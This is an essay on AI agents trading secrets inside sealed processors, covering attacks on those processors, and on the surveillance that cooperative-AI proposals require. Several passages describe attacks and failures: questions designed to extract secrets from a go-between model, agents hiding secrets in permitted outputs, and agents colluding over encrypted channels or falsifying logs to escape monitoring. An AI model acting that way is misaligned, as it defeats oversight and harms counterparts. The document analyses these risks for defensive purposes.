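Agents can agree on the price of a car without revealing their limits to each other, but selling a secret is harder. A buyer can't tell what a piece of information is worth without seeing it, and no longer needs to pay after seeing it. Economists call this Arrow's disclosure paradox, after the economist Kenneth Arrow, who described it in 1962.

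*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of John Harrison, an English clockmaker who worked out how to find longitude at sea. He showed officials his clock and then spent decades fighting them for his reward. Sellers can ask for a non-disclosure agreement, but they still have to notice a breach and prove it in court. They can also refuse to show anything before payment, but then buyers will pay only what average information is worth, and sellers with something better will withdraw, as the owners of good used cars do.

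Unlike a person, a program can erase what it has seen, but whoever shared the information needs a way to check that the program has erased it.

### How a sealed processor works

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a sealed area of a processor that keeps data from the machine's own operator and can prove which program it is running. Two agents could use one for a sale like this:

1. Both sides read and agree on a program, which specifies what may leave the TEE, such as a signed contract or the words "no deal". Each side computes the program's hash, the short fingerprint that identifies it.
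2. The operator loads the program. The processor encrypts the program's memory and stops all other software on the machine, including the operating system, from reading it.
3. Each side sends a new random number. The processor signs that number together with the hash of the running program, using a key that comes from a secret inside the chip. This proof is called remote attestation, and the random number stops anyone from reusing an old one.
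4. Each side checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the hash with its own. If everything matches, it sends its secrets in encrypted form.
5. The program runs, releases the agreed output and erases everything else.

The TEE proves which program it is running but doesn't check whether the program is a good one, so it can give a valid proof for a program that keeps a copy of the secrets. The principals themselves don't forget anything. Copies of their agents read the secrets inside the TEE and then disappear, much as in the sealed box that DiGiovanni and Clifton suggested for reading code.

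### What a player gains by forgetting

Game theorists usually assume that players remember everything they have seen and done. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, drop this assumption by imagining a pill that erases chosen memories. A player who takes it can no longer tell apart some situations that it could before. The other players can see that it took the pill, and it remembers doing so.

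In one example, a spy sells a list of names. The buyer pays through a go-between, reads the list, and gets a refund only after forgetting it. The same scheme works for more ordinary sales.

Suppose a delivery firm, Red, must build a depot in the north or the south of a town. The right choice earns 100 and the wrong one earns nothing, so a guess is worth 50 on average. Green has a customer survey with an even chance of showing which choice is right. If it doesn't show that, it is useless to Red. A supermarket would pay Green 30 for the survey, but only if Red doesn't have it.

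Red would pay at most 25 for the survey without reading it, because the survey is worth 50 to Red half the time. Green won't accept that. Suppose instead that Red deposits 40 with a go-between and reads the survey. The table shows what Red earns on average from each choice it could then make.

| | Keep the survey and pay | Forget it and take the refund | Remember it and take the refund |
|---|---|---|---|
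| **Survey settles the question** | 60 | 50 | 100 |
| **Survey is useless to Red** | 10 | 50 | 50 |

If Red can get its money back and still remember the survey, Red never pays, so Green never shows the survey. If Red must forget the survey to get a refund, it pays whenever the survey is useful. Red then earns 55 on average instead of 50, and Green earns 35 instead of 30.

Forgetting can also help a seller at its customers' expense. Suppose a shop offers the same customer an item on each of two days. The most the customer would pay is the same both days and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 dollars. A shop that remembers the first day will raise its price to a customer who bought, so some customers wait even when the first price is below what they would pay. In equilibrium, the shop charges 30 dollars on the first day, then 60 to those who bought and 30 to those who didn't, and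 earns an average of 45 dollars per customer over the two days. A shop that deletes its purchase histories charges 50 dollars each day and earns an average of 50, but the customer's average gain falls from 32.50 to 25 dollars.

In another of Schlegel and Sun's examples, a carpet buyer keeps forgetting how long he has been haggling. The seller can't wear him down, so she accepts $4,000 for a carpet she had priced at $10,000. If only one side can forget, that side may use this to get a better deal.

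Schlegel and Sun also suggest that generals could inspect each other's bases, negotiate, and then forget what they saw. In the territorial dispute, this would protect side 2's weak point both in this dispute and in later ones. But a TEE can only make software forget, so someone would have to describe the base in data that both sides trusted.

### Selling an invention

Stephenson and colleagues apply credible forgetting to inventions. In their proposal, called NDAI after the non-disclosure agreement (NDA), an inventor's agent shows the whole invention to an investor's agent inside a TEE. If the agents agree on a price, the program releases the invention to the investor and the money to the inventor; otherwise, it deletes the session.

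Suppose an invention is worth 1 million dollars with the investor's help and 200,000 without it. Stephenson and colleagues assume that the agents split the additional 800,000 equally, so the inventor receives 600,000 and the investor gains 400,000. In general, if the inventor could get a fraction α of the value without the investor, the price is (1 + α)/2 of the value. They prove that, with a secure TEE and agents that make no mistakes, full disclosure at this price is the only equilibrium. Without the TEE, the inventor discloses nothing and the investor gets nothing.

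Agents that make mistakes can still be useful. Suppose inventions are equally likely to be worth anything up to $1 million, α is 0.2, and the investor's agent offers too much or too little at random. The investor still gains on average if the errors are no larger than $400,000 either way. If every offer is capped at $600,000, the investor can tolerate errors of up to $600,000. But the inventor's agent rejects every offer below the fair price, so half of the deals fail.

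An inventor could instead use zero-knowledge proofs to demonstrate particular facts about the invention. Stephenson and colleagues object that a buyer may not know what to ask. Someone who wants a forklift might receive valid proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds, and then discover that the product is an elephant. Proving that something is possible can also help rivals, even if the proof doesn't show how it's done.

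#### How valuable a secret can a TEE protect?

The model allows for dishonest TEE providers by splitting the secret among five of them, so that any three can reconstruct it. If P is the chance of catching three conspirators and C is what each would lose, stealing a secret of value V doesn't pay as long as

(1 − P)V/3 ≤ PC

Stephenson and colleagues put P at 4.4% and C at $7.5 billion, mostly the provider's future profits from selling TEE services, which limits V to about $1 billion. They call their assumptions "somewhat ad hoc", and the result is sensitive to them. For example, the 4.4% figure assumes that conspiracies are easier to detect than lone thefts. Without that assumption, P is 1.5% and the limit on V falls to about $340 million.

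The limit also applies to the total value of everything the conspirators could steal at once, so a million car sales with 1,000 dollars at stake in each would reach it. The calculation assumes the thief is a company with billions to lose, which doesn't describe a technician or an outside hacker.

Splitting the secret makes theft harder for outsiders too, but an agent has to read the whole invention to judge it. At least one machine will therefore hold the complete secret while the agents bargain, unless the providers run the agent under secure multiparty computation (MPC), which is far too slow for a language model.

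#### Do agents know when it is safe to talk?

A language model can't detect whether it is running in a TEE, so it has to rely on the information it is given. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested how ten models responded to different evidence about whether they were in one. Each model played an inventor's agent answering an investor's question, and another model scored how much the answer revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The study simulated the TEE and its proofs.

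| What the inventor's agent learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It was not in a TEE | 0.30 |
| It was in a TEE | 0.45 |
| It was in a TEE, and the proof passed | 0.47 |
| It was in a TEE, but the proof failed | 0.09 |

An unsupported claim raised disclosure by almost half, so a dishonest investor could learn more just by making one. Adding a valid proof barely changed average disclosure, but models varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell from about 0.75 to 0.22. All ten models disclosed less when the proof failed.

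The safest remedy may be to have ordinary software, rather than the model, check the proof before giving the agent any secrets. But that wouldn't ensure that the agent uses the protection well. Bottazzi and Park also tried sealed negotiations in the board game Diplomacy. They expected the models to form more alliances, but the models formed fewer and weaker ones.

### A language model as go-between

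In an NDAI sale, each side has its own agent. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving everyone's secrets to a single model instead. The parties agree beforehand on the model, its instructions, the inputs it accepts and the answers it may give. For example, two research groups could find out whether they are working on the same question without showing each other their ideas. MPC can't easily do this, because nobody can write a formula for "the same question".

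The go-between has to meet three requirements:

- It keeps nothing from one task to the next.
- Fixed rules control what goes in and out, and the parties can check them.
- The model is good enough at the task and does what the parties expect.

Shumailov and colleagues said in January 2025 that developers could meet these requirements only partly. Their test model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was right only 35% of the time when it checked proposed solutions to a map-colouring puzzle. It succeeded more often when it wrote a program to do the check. Models have improved greatly since then, but a go-between could still leave exact calculations to ordinary code.

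Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a working version with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one example, three parties with private lists of drugs want to know which drug classes with a bleeding risk they all prescribe. The go-between can answer "anticoagulants and NSAIDs" without naming any drug on the lists.

The table compares this approach with MPC.

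| | MPC | Language model in a TEE |
|---|---|---|
| **Time** | About five minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model | 2 to 3 seconds per answer, or 11 to 41 with checks for leaks |
| **Suitable tasks** | Those with an exact formula | Almost anything the parties can describe in words |
| **Whom the parties must trust** | Enough of the participants not to collude | The chip maker, whoever guards the machine, and the model |
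| **Evidence that it is safe** | Mathematical proof, under stated assumptions | Tests of the hardware and the model |

MPC is the better choice for checking whether any price would suit both sides of a car sale, because it takes a fraction of a second and doesn't rely on a chip maker. Of the two, only a TEE is fast enough for judging an invention or comparing research plans.

### Breaking into the box

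The parties have to trust the chip maker because it knows either the keys that sign the proofs or the secrets used to generate those keys (Sakurai, 2026, *TEE Anchor*). Others may learn those secrets too. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that researchers extracted a root secret from one generation of AMD server chips using software alone.

TEEs are also vulnerable to attackers with physical access. In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that worked on the latest Intel and AMD TEEs. According to SecurityWeek, it also undermined the proofs that Nvidia's graphics processors produce. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the company's products are still not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind, and AMD takes the same position. Sakurai says a fix would require changes to the processor and isn't realistic in 2026. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel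 TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes a later attack that can make an attacker's program pass the check as a trusted one. It requires control of the server but only brief physical access.

These attacks matter most when the counterpart owns the machine. If the seller in the car sale hosts the TEE in his own office and is determined to break into it, the buyer has little protection. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* raises the same problem for open networks, where anyone may supply the hardware. A guarded data centre is safer, so Sakurai proposes that organisations issue certificates for the chips in their care. Checking a certificate takes about five milliseconds, and Intel has a similar scheme for its own chips. But TEEs were meant to remove the need to trust whoever runs the machine, and these certificates still require users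 to trust the operator, at least to keep intruders out.

The operator may not need physical access either. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports two flaws that let a malicious operator read protected data on AMD servers. One also lets the operator forge the proof of which program is running. AMD planned to send server makers the remaining fixes in November and December 2026. Fixes like these can't undo the disclosure of secrets that someone has already copied.

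### Secrets in the permitted output

Even a flawless TEE has to release an answer, and that answer can carry a secret. An agent could hide a crucial step of an invention in the wording of a long contract. A program that can output only a price and a date would leave much less room for this.

Even a choice between buying and refusing can reveal the secret. In the depot example, Red could tell its agent to keep the survey only if it says "south" and to take the refund otherwise. Whenever the refund arrives, Red builds in the north. If the survey said "north", Red has used it for free. This raises Red's average payoff from 55 to 65. With ten possible sites instead of two, Red could use this trick for only one of them. Green could ask to inspect the agent's instructions, but those may contain Red's secrets.

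An attacker can also get a model to reveal what it knows. Duddu and He tested this by asking their go-between questions designed to extract particular secrets. Without defences, the models revealed secrets in 49% to 100% of attempts. Duddu and He then trained the models to resist and added a second model that checked each answer and rewrote it if necessary, which cut the rate to between 0% and 4%. The true rate may be higher, because they counted only secrets that an automatic detector had identified beforehand.

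Persuasion is less of a threat in an NDAI sale, where the inventor's agent is supposed to reveal everything inside the TEE, though the investor's agent might still talk it into accepting a bad price. Persuasion is a greater threat to a go-between because it sends its answers to people outside the TEE.

### What is in use

By late 2026, Google, Microsoft and Amazon rented out TEEs that could run large models on graphics processors. Meta uses TEEs in Private Processing, which lets AI features work on WhatsApp messages without Meta reading them. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a weakness affecting this system can let a user's device check a genuine machine but send its data to a compromised one.

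Private Processing protects users from the company that handles their data, but it doesn't have to contain two agents with opposed interests. Published work on agents that bargain inside TEEs still consists of theory, simulations and prototypes. Bottazzi and Park built a prototype app that matched people by comparing their private profiles, but they couldn't reliably measure how well it worked because the profiles varied too much.

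The invention test ran outside a trusted execution environment (TEE), partly to save money. A TEE would also have hidden the conversations that needed to be scored. An overseer checking whether two agents were colluding inside a TEE would face the same difficulty.

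## Do proposals for cooperative AI underestimate the surveillance they need?

An overseer who can't see inside a sealed processor, or a counterpart who wants to know whether an agent keeps its promises, may ask the agents' owners to keep records. Such records may amount to surveillance, which here means systematic collection of information about identifiable agents or principals that outlasts one interaction. A buyer's agent that reveals its principal's price limit once is making a disclosure, but a company that files the limit under the buyer's name, along with what he paid for his sofa and his insurance, is carrying out surveillance, even if nobody ever opens the file.

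The charge against proposals for cooperative AI is that they need a great deal of surveillance and that their authors barely notice. A proposal can need that much surveillance without underestimating it, if its authors say so openly.

### What the proposals ask for

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sets out a research field devoted to helping people and machines cooperate. In one of its examples, two researchers are choosing between two problems to work on. One strongly prefers the first problem. The other is happy with either as long as they work together. She may pick the wrong one if she doesn't know her colleague's preference, but that single fact is all she needs to choose correctly.

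In principle, agents need only predict each other's strategies, but Dafoe and colleagues think they can rarely predict them from behaviour alone, because there are too many possible strategies and the parties have reasons to mislead. They therefore want agents to understand the causes of behaviour too, such as preferences, beliefs and private information. One method they mention, inverse reinforcement learning, infers what a person wants from their behaviour while the person is "oblivious or indifferent to the learner".

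"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" mentions privacy in two places, a question about how self-driving cars could share video and a discussion of cryptography that lets the owner of some data permit one narrow use of it. Its section on downsides covers exclusion, collusion and coercion, but not privacy. That section warns that knowing a target's weaknesses helps with coercion, but suggests that if everyone gets better at coercion the gains will largely cancel, as when two chess players both train. Knowledge about people is unlikely to spread so evenly. An insurer's agent that bargains with a million customers can learn what makes each kind of customer give way, while each customer's agent can learn only from its own dealings with the insurer.

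Hammond and colleagues say more directly that reputation systems for widely used agents will need someone to monitor what the agents do. Someone will also have to check on the companies behind them, which might claim to run one agent while running another. They write that this raises "clear and important privacy concerns" and call for research into remedies, such as cryptographic proof of which model produced an answer. They don't say how much monitoring would be enough.

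*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is entirely about monitoring. It assesses agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs, in more and less intrusive versions, as ways to learn where, why, how and by whom agents are used. Chan and colleagues argue that some harms appear only slowly. An agent that screens applicants, interviews them and decides whom to hire might be biased in a way that nobody can see until years of decisions are compared. That is a good reason to keep records, and to keep them for a long time. The company running an agent can already see all its inputs and outputs, but Chan and colleagues note that it may choose not to store the inputs, out of respect for its users. A duty to keep logs would limit that choice.

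*Governing AI Agents* (2025) adds that consumers are unlikely to trust AI agents with important tasks without such visibility, and that developers can build these agents to record their own activities in detail, which human agents don't do.

In their later work on agent infrastructure, Chan and colleagues propose linking each agent to a principal, whose name can stay private. They also suggest using certificates to warn agents about others that lack safeguards, as browsers warn users about insecure websites. Certification might be voluntary, but unravelling would put pressure on agents without certificates.

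The proposed systems include ways to undo an agent's actions and a protocol by which agents forget confidential information after an interaction. These conflict, because nobody can reverse a mistaken payment without a record of it. A time limit would help. For example, both sides could keep the record for 30 days and then erase it.

#### Bargaining over everything

The most ambitious proposal, Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a factory and its neighbours could settle a dispute over smoke without a regulator if bargaining were cheap and easy. Bargaining among thousands of people is expensive and difficult, but Krier argues that personal agents could change this by negotiating constantly on everyone's behalf. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

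In Krier's main example, a family's agent knows that their child has asthma and asks a high price for letting diesel lorries use their street. A lorry's agent sees the price and pays it or takes another route. If a neighbour goes into labour, everyone's agents drop their prices to clear her way to hospital. In another example, a health insurer's agent looks at a customer's eating habits and offers a discount if the customer's own agent will discourage sugary purchases. Krier wants agents to stream "context-rich preferences into live markets", down to how much quiet a newborn needs for a nap.

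He says the privacy problems don't seem "fundamentally intractable" and suggests zero-knowledge proofs and differential privacy. *The Coasean Singularity*, an economics paper on the same prospect, expects agents to make it cheaper to find out preferences, enforce contracts and verify identities. It also lists privacy among the new problems for regulators. The savings and the privacy problem are closely linked, because each saving comes from making information about people easier to get. Obadia (2026), writing for the British public research funding agency ARIA, also imagines agents that keep adjusting to our preferences and that negotiate and verify for us.

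#### A standard for agents that stay closed

The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol takes nearly the opposite approach. This open standard lets agents built by different companies find out what the others can do, agree on a format and manage a shared task. According to the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, they can do this without access to each other's "internal state, memory, or tools". IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* presents this as a way to protect privacy and trade secrets.

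A buyer's agent using A2A doesn't have to show the file that contains its limit. But it can still reveal the limit in the messages it writes, and most of the leaks in the *AgentLeak* tests were in agents' messages.

| Proposal | What it needs someone to disclose | To whom | For how long | Do the authors discuss the privacy cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafoe and colleagues on cooperative skills | Preferences, private information, strategies and past conduct | Counterparts and reputation systems | Not stated, but reputations need lasting records | Briefly, and not among the downsides |
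| Hammond and colleagues on multi-agent risks | Agents' actions, and which agents and data companies really use | Monitors and reputation systems | Not stated, but reputations need lasting records | Yes, mostly as a problem for research |
| Chan and colleagues on visibility | Which agent acted, and what it did | The company running the agent, and regulators | Long enough to trace slow harms | Yes, along with the risk of concentrating power |
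| Chan and colleagues on infrastructure | Who answers for an agent, and certified facts about it | Counterparts, authorised parties or an intermediary | As long as someone may need to hold the principal to account | Yes, with ways to hide names |
| Krier on everyday bargaining | Detailed preferences, and sometimes health and habits | The principal's own agent, then neighbours, firms and insurers through prices and offers | Continuously | Briefly, as a solvable problem |
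| A2A | What an agent can do, and whatever the task needs | The other agent | The task, which can take days, plus whatever the recipient keeps | The design hides agents' inner workings, but not what they write |

### Why agents need so much access

Before an agent can bargain for its principal, it must know what the principal wants, but people find many of their preferences hard to state. Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* describes research showing that central matching works well when a questionnaire can capture what people want, and fails when their wishes depend on context. A homeowner can easily ask for a builder who turns up on time and stays within budget, but she will find it harder to describe her taste in living rooms. Language models can extract such tastes from unstructured material, most obviously her messages, photographs and past purchases.

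Deals also need checking. If a haulage firm agrees to pay whenever its lorries use a street, someone has to log which lorries pass. And if a household can get a better deal by claiming a medical need, other people's agents will ask for evidence, perhaps including what the household claimed last month. The household's agent can supply that evidence only if it can access the relevant records, so each demand for proof gives the household a reason to connect another account.

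Meredith Whittaker, the president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, has made this access her main objection to agents. Axbom (2025) quotes her as saying that an agent that arranges a night out needs the user's browser, credit card, calendar and messages, with "something that looks like root permission". Root permission is the unrestricted control that an operating system gives its administrator. In 2026 she responded to a prediction by Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, that the company's Copilot assistant could do a family's Christmas shopping by following their group chats. The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’* reports her saying that this would take access to her card, browser, home address, calendar and Signal account, and the power to message her siblings. She said that, for Signal, such access would amount to "a kind of a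 backdoor".

Signal encrypts a message on the sender's phone, and only the recipient's phone can decrypt it. An agent on either phone can read the message before encryption or after decryption, so the encryption does not hide the message from the agent. Whittaker has called agents an "existential threat" to secure messaging (Nolan, 2025, *AI agents are an 'existential threat' to secure messaging*). She also worries that anyone who tricks an agent gains access to everything the agent can access.

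Many people willingly grant this access. Krebs on Security (2026) describes the rapid spread of OpenClaw, a free agent released in November 2025 that runs on the user's own computer. It can manage an inbox and calendar, run programs and connect to chat apps including Signal. It is most useful when it has complete access to its user's digital life.

An agent could read a chat, buy the presents and keep nothing, which would be access but not surveillance in the sense used here. Access can easily become surveillance, as with Meta's Muse, which updates profiles of its users' contacts every hour. Whittaker's remark in 2025 that agents would probably read everything "in the clear" is partly out of date, because sealed processors can now hide a user's messages from the company that handles them. But these processors don't help the siblings in the family chat, who chose an encrypted service and now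 have a machine reading what they write.

Research on cooperative AI tends to miss this surveillance because of how researchers defined the field. Dafoe and colleagues separate "vertical" problems, between a person and that person's own agent, from "horizontal" problems between different principals. They concentrate on the horizontal problems and take each agent's goals as given, which leaves out the private information, such as email, that the agent has already read to learn those goals.

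The agent that reads a user's inbox may also serve the aims of developers, platforms and advertisers, which Stocker and Lehr (2025) call "shadow principals" in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*. Krier expects competition to weed out disloyal agents, since users can switch very easily. But an agent that has spent five years learning its user's habits is hard to replace unless the user can move the profile it has built, and moving it gives a second company a copy.

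### How far the replies go

Defenders of these proposals can point out that many tasks need very little information. Two vans meeting in a lane only need to know who keeps left. Even some of Krier's examples need little. A commuter who will share a car if it adds less than ten minutes to the trip can have an agent that answers yes or no to each proposed route. Whittaker's Christmas shopper could type in five names, five presents and a budget, and authorise a single payment. The agent would then have no reason to read the family chat. That surveillance would save the shopper ten minutes of typing but would not help agents cooperate. This defence is weaker for the homeowner with particular taste in living rooms, who may not know what to tell the agent.

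#### Putting a price on clean air

Another reply is that cryptography can protect the information. The asthma example is a fair test, because Krier names the techniques he would use.

Suppose 20 households live on the street. Nineteen each ask a lorry for 5 cents, and the family with the asthmatic child asks for 2.05 dollars. If each agent broadcasts its own price, any haulage firm can see which house is unusual. Secure multiparty computation could hide the individual prices by showing the lorry only the total, 3 dollars. But when the family goes on holiday and stops asking, the total falls to 95 cents. Anyone who kept the old totals and knows who is away can subtract one from the other to get the family's price.

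Differential privacy guards against such comparisons by adding noise. If a household may ask for up to 3 dollars, protection at ε = 1 means an average error of 3 dollars, as much as the whole street's price. If the noise were instead added once to the 300-dollar total for 100 similar streets, the error would be only 1%. But lorries would then face one price for the whole district and have no reason to avoid the street where the child lives.

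Live prices make this worse because each new price weakens the privacy protection. Hourly pricing releases 720 prices over a 30-day month. In the simplest calculation, keeping the whole month within ε = 1 multiplies the noise by 720, to 2,160 dollars. A tighter calculation, which accepts a tiny chance that the guarantee fails, can reduce the noise to a few hundred dollars, still roughly the size of the district's total. Fixing the price once a month would avoid the problem, but the price couldn't then reflect short-term needs such as a newborn's nap.

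Cryptography suits another of Krier's ideas much better, in which homeowners form a bargaining club when a developer wants to build in their neighbourhood. Each homeowner privately enters the least they would accept, and the developer sees one combined offer. Combining these amounts takes only simple arithmetic, which secure computation handles well, and it happens once.

If every owner has to agree, an owner can gain by overstating the price they would accept. Krier says owners would do best to be honest because everyone receives the same price, but when agreement must be unanimous, the owner with the highest demand sets that price. Suppose nine owners would accept 5,000 dollars and the tenth wants 20,000. The common price has to be 20,000, and if the tenth owner suspects that the developer would pay 30,000 each, that owner has a reason to ask for 30,000. Krier proposes reducing the voting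 weight of people who keep making excessive demands, or charging them a fee. To do that, someone has to keep a history of each household's bids, even if the price calculation itself is perfectly private.

#### What people already tell brokers and banks

People also disclose much to human intermediaries. A client's estate agent knows what she can afford, and her solicitor knows why she is moving. Banks must check their customers' identities, and ride-hailing companies verify their drivers, which reassures passengers. Employers monitor staff, and shareholders demand audits. Chan and colleagues cite such arrangements to argue that visibility is a normal part of delegating work, even though it reduces privacy.

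This is a good argument against treating every record as objectionable. Agents could even improve on human intermediaries in one respect, if they run on hardware that makes them forget what they learned.

The comparison fails because a personal agent may see what its user eats and read their messages, which a solicitor or estate agent does not. The company behind the agent may also serve the other side of the deal. The difficulty of bargaining, which Krier wants to remove, has also given people some protection. For example, nobody has compiled a list of how much each household on a street minds leaf blowers, because until now such a list would have had no use.

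### Private channels and oversight

The tools that hide a principal's secrets from a counterpart also hide them from anyone checking on the agents. Suppose two delivery firms, Red and Blue, let their agents talk over an encrypted channel to keep their vans out of each other's way. The agents could use the same channel to divide the town's customers between the firms and raise prices, and an outsider would see only encrypted traffic in either case.

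Dafoe and colleagues count collusion among the downsides of cooperation, because agents that cooperate well may do so at the expense of everyone else. Collusion is also a safety problem because it would defeat any scheme in which one AI system checks another. Hammond and colleagues ask for better monitoring but warn against intruding unnecessarily on what agents say to each other. Both requests are reasonable, but an overseer can't fully satisfy both.

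Reading every message would be the most thorough form of oversight, but the overseer would hold both sides' secrets in every deal, which would make it a tempting target. It might still miss some collusion, because companies' pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without exchanging messages. Hammond and colleagues cite evidence of this from the German petrol market, where economists found it by studying prices. An overseer that studies results this way doesn't need access to private conversations, although prices can also rise for innocent reasons.

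When agents only need to run a fixed calculation, an overseer could approve the program in advance and ask for proof that the agents ran only that program. The overseer would learn nothing about the inputs. Open-ended conversation is harder to oversee because no one knows beforehand what the agents will discuss.

Each principal could keep an encrypted log of its own agent's conversations and open a few when the overseer asks. If the overseer picks 1% at random and two agents collude in 300 conversations, it has about a 95% chance of reading at least one of them. An honest principal whose agent has 300 conversations a year would have about three of them read. This is much less intrusive than reading everything, and no central store holds both sides' messages. But it works only if the reader can recognise collusion and if software outside the agent writes the log, since a colluding agent could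 also falsify its own records. The logs are still a form of surveillance, because principals have to keep them until someone asks for them.

Random checks are poorly suited to harms that show up only across many agents. Hammond and colleagues suggest using tamper-evident logs and permanent identifiers to spot suspicious patterns in whole networks. Someone has to combine records from many principals to do this, and the combined records can then be used for other purposes. Airports, for example, began using aircraft position data to bill for landings.

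A principal monitoring its own agent faces less of a conflict, because it can read the agent's messages without disclosing anything new about itself. However, it will also see whatever the counterpart's agent wrote.

### Which proposals underestimate it

A useful test is to take away every lasting record about identifiable parties and see how much of each proposal still works.

Everyday bargaining loses the most, and the charge that proposals underestimate the surveillance they need applies to it in full. A developer could still make a single deal with some homeowners, but the insurer's discount for eating well and the penalties for repeated excessive bids would have to go. Live prices for each street would be hard to keep, since anyone who saw them could store them. Krier says that users should have complete privacy and control over the profile their agent builds. That might protect them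 from the agent's maker, but prices and offers could still reveal what is in the profile.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* underestimates the surveillance that some of its proposals need. This criticism applies to reputation systems and to learning people's preferences by watching them over time, but not to conventions, contracts or honest talk between parties with shared interests. Dafoe and colleagues were writing a research agenda and had no product to defend, but they left surveillance out of their list of the field's dangers.

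Without data collection, little would remain of the visibility proposals. Chan and colleagues are open about what they want to collect, compare more and less intrusive versions, and ask for further study rather than immediate adoption. Readers may reasonably decide that the proposals require too much disclosure, but Chan and colleagues did not conceal how much they require, and neither did Hammond and colleagues. Agent infrastructure is a mixed case, because certificates about an agent's software could work without a file on its owner, while incident reports and legal accountability need to be traceable to someone.

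The A2A standard would work almost unchanged without surveillance, so it doesn't underestimate how much it needs. Its wide use could still increase the demand for surveillance elsewhere. An agent that keeps its code and memory private can't use them to prove that it will keep a promise, so a counterpart has more reason to ask for its record of past behavior.
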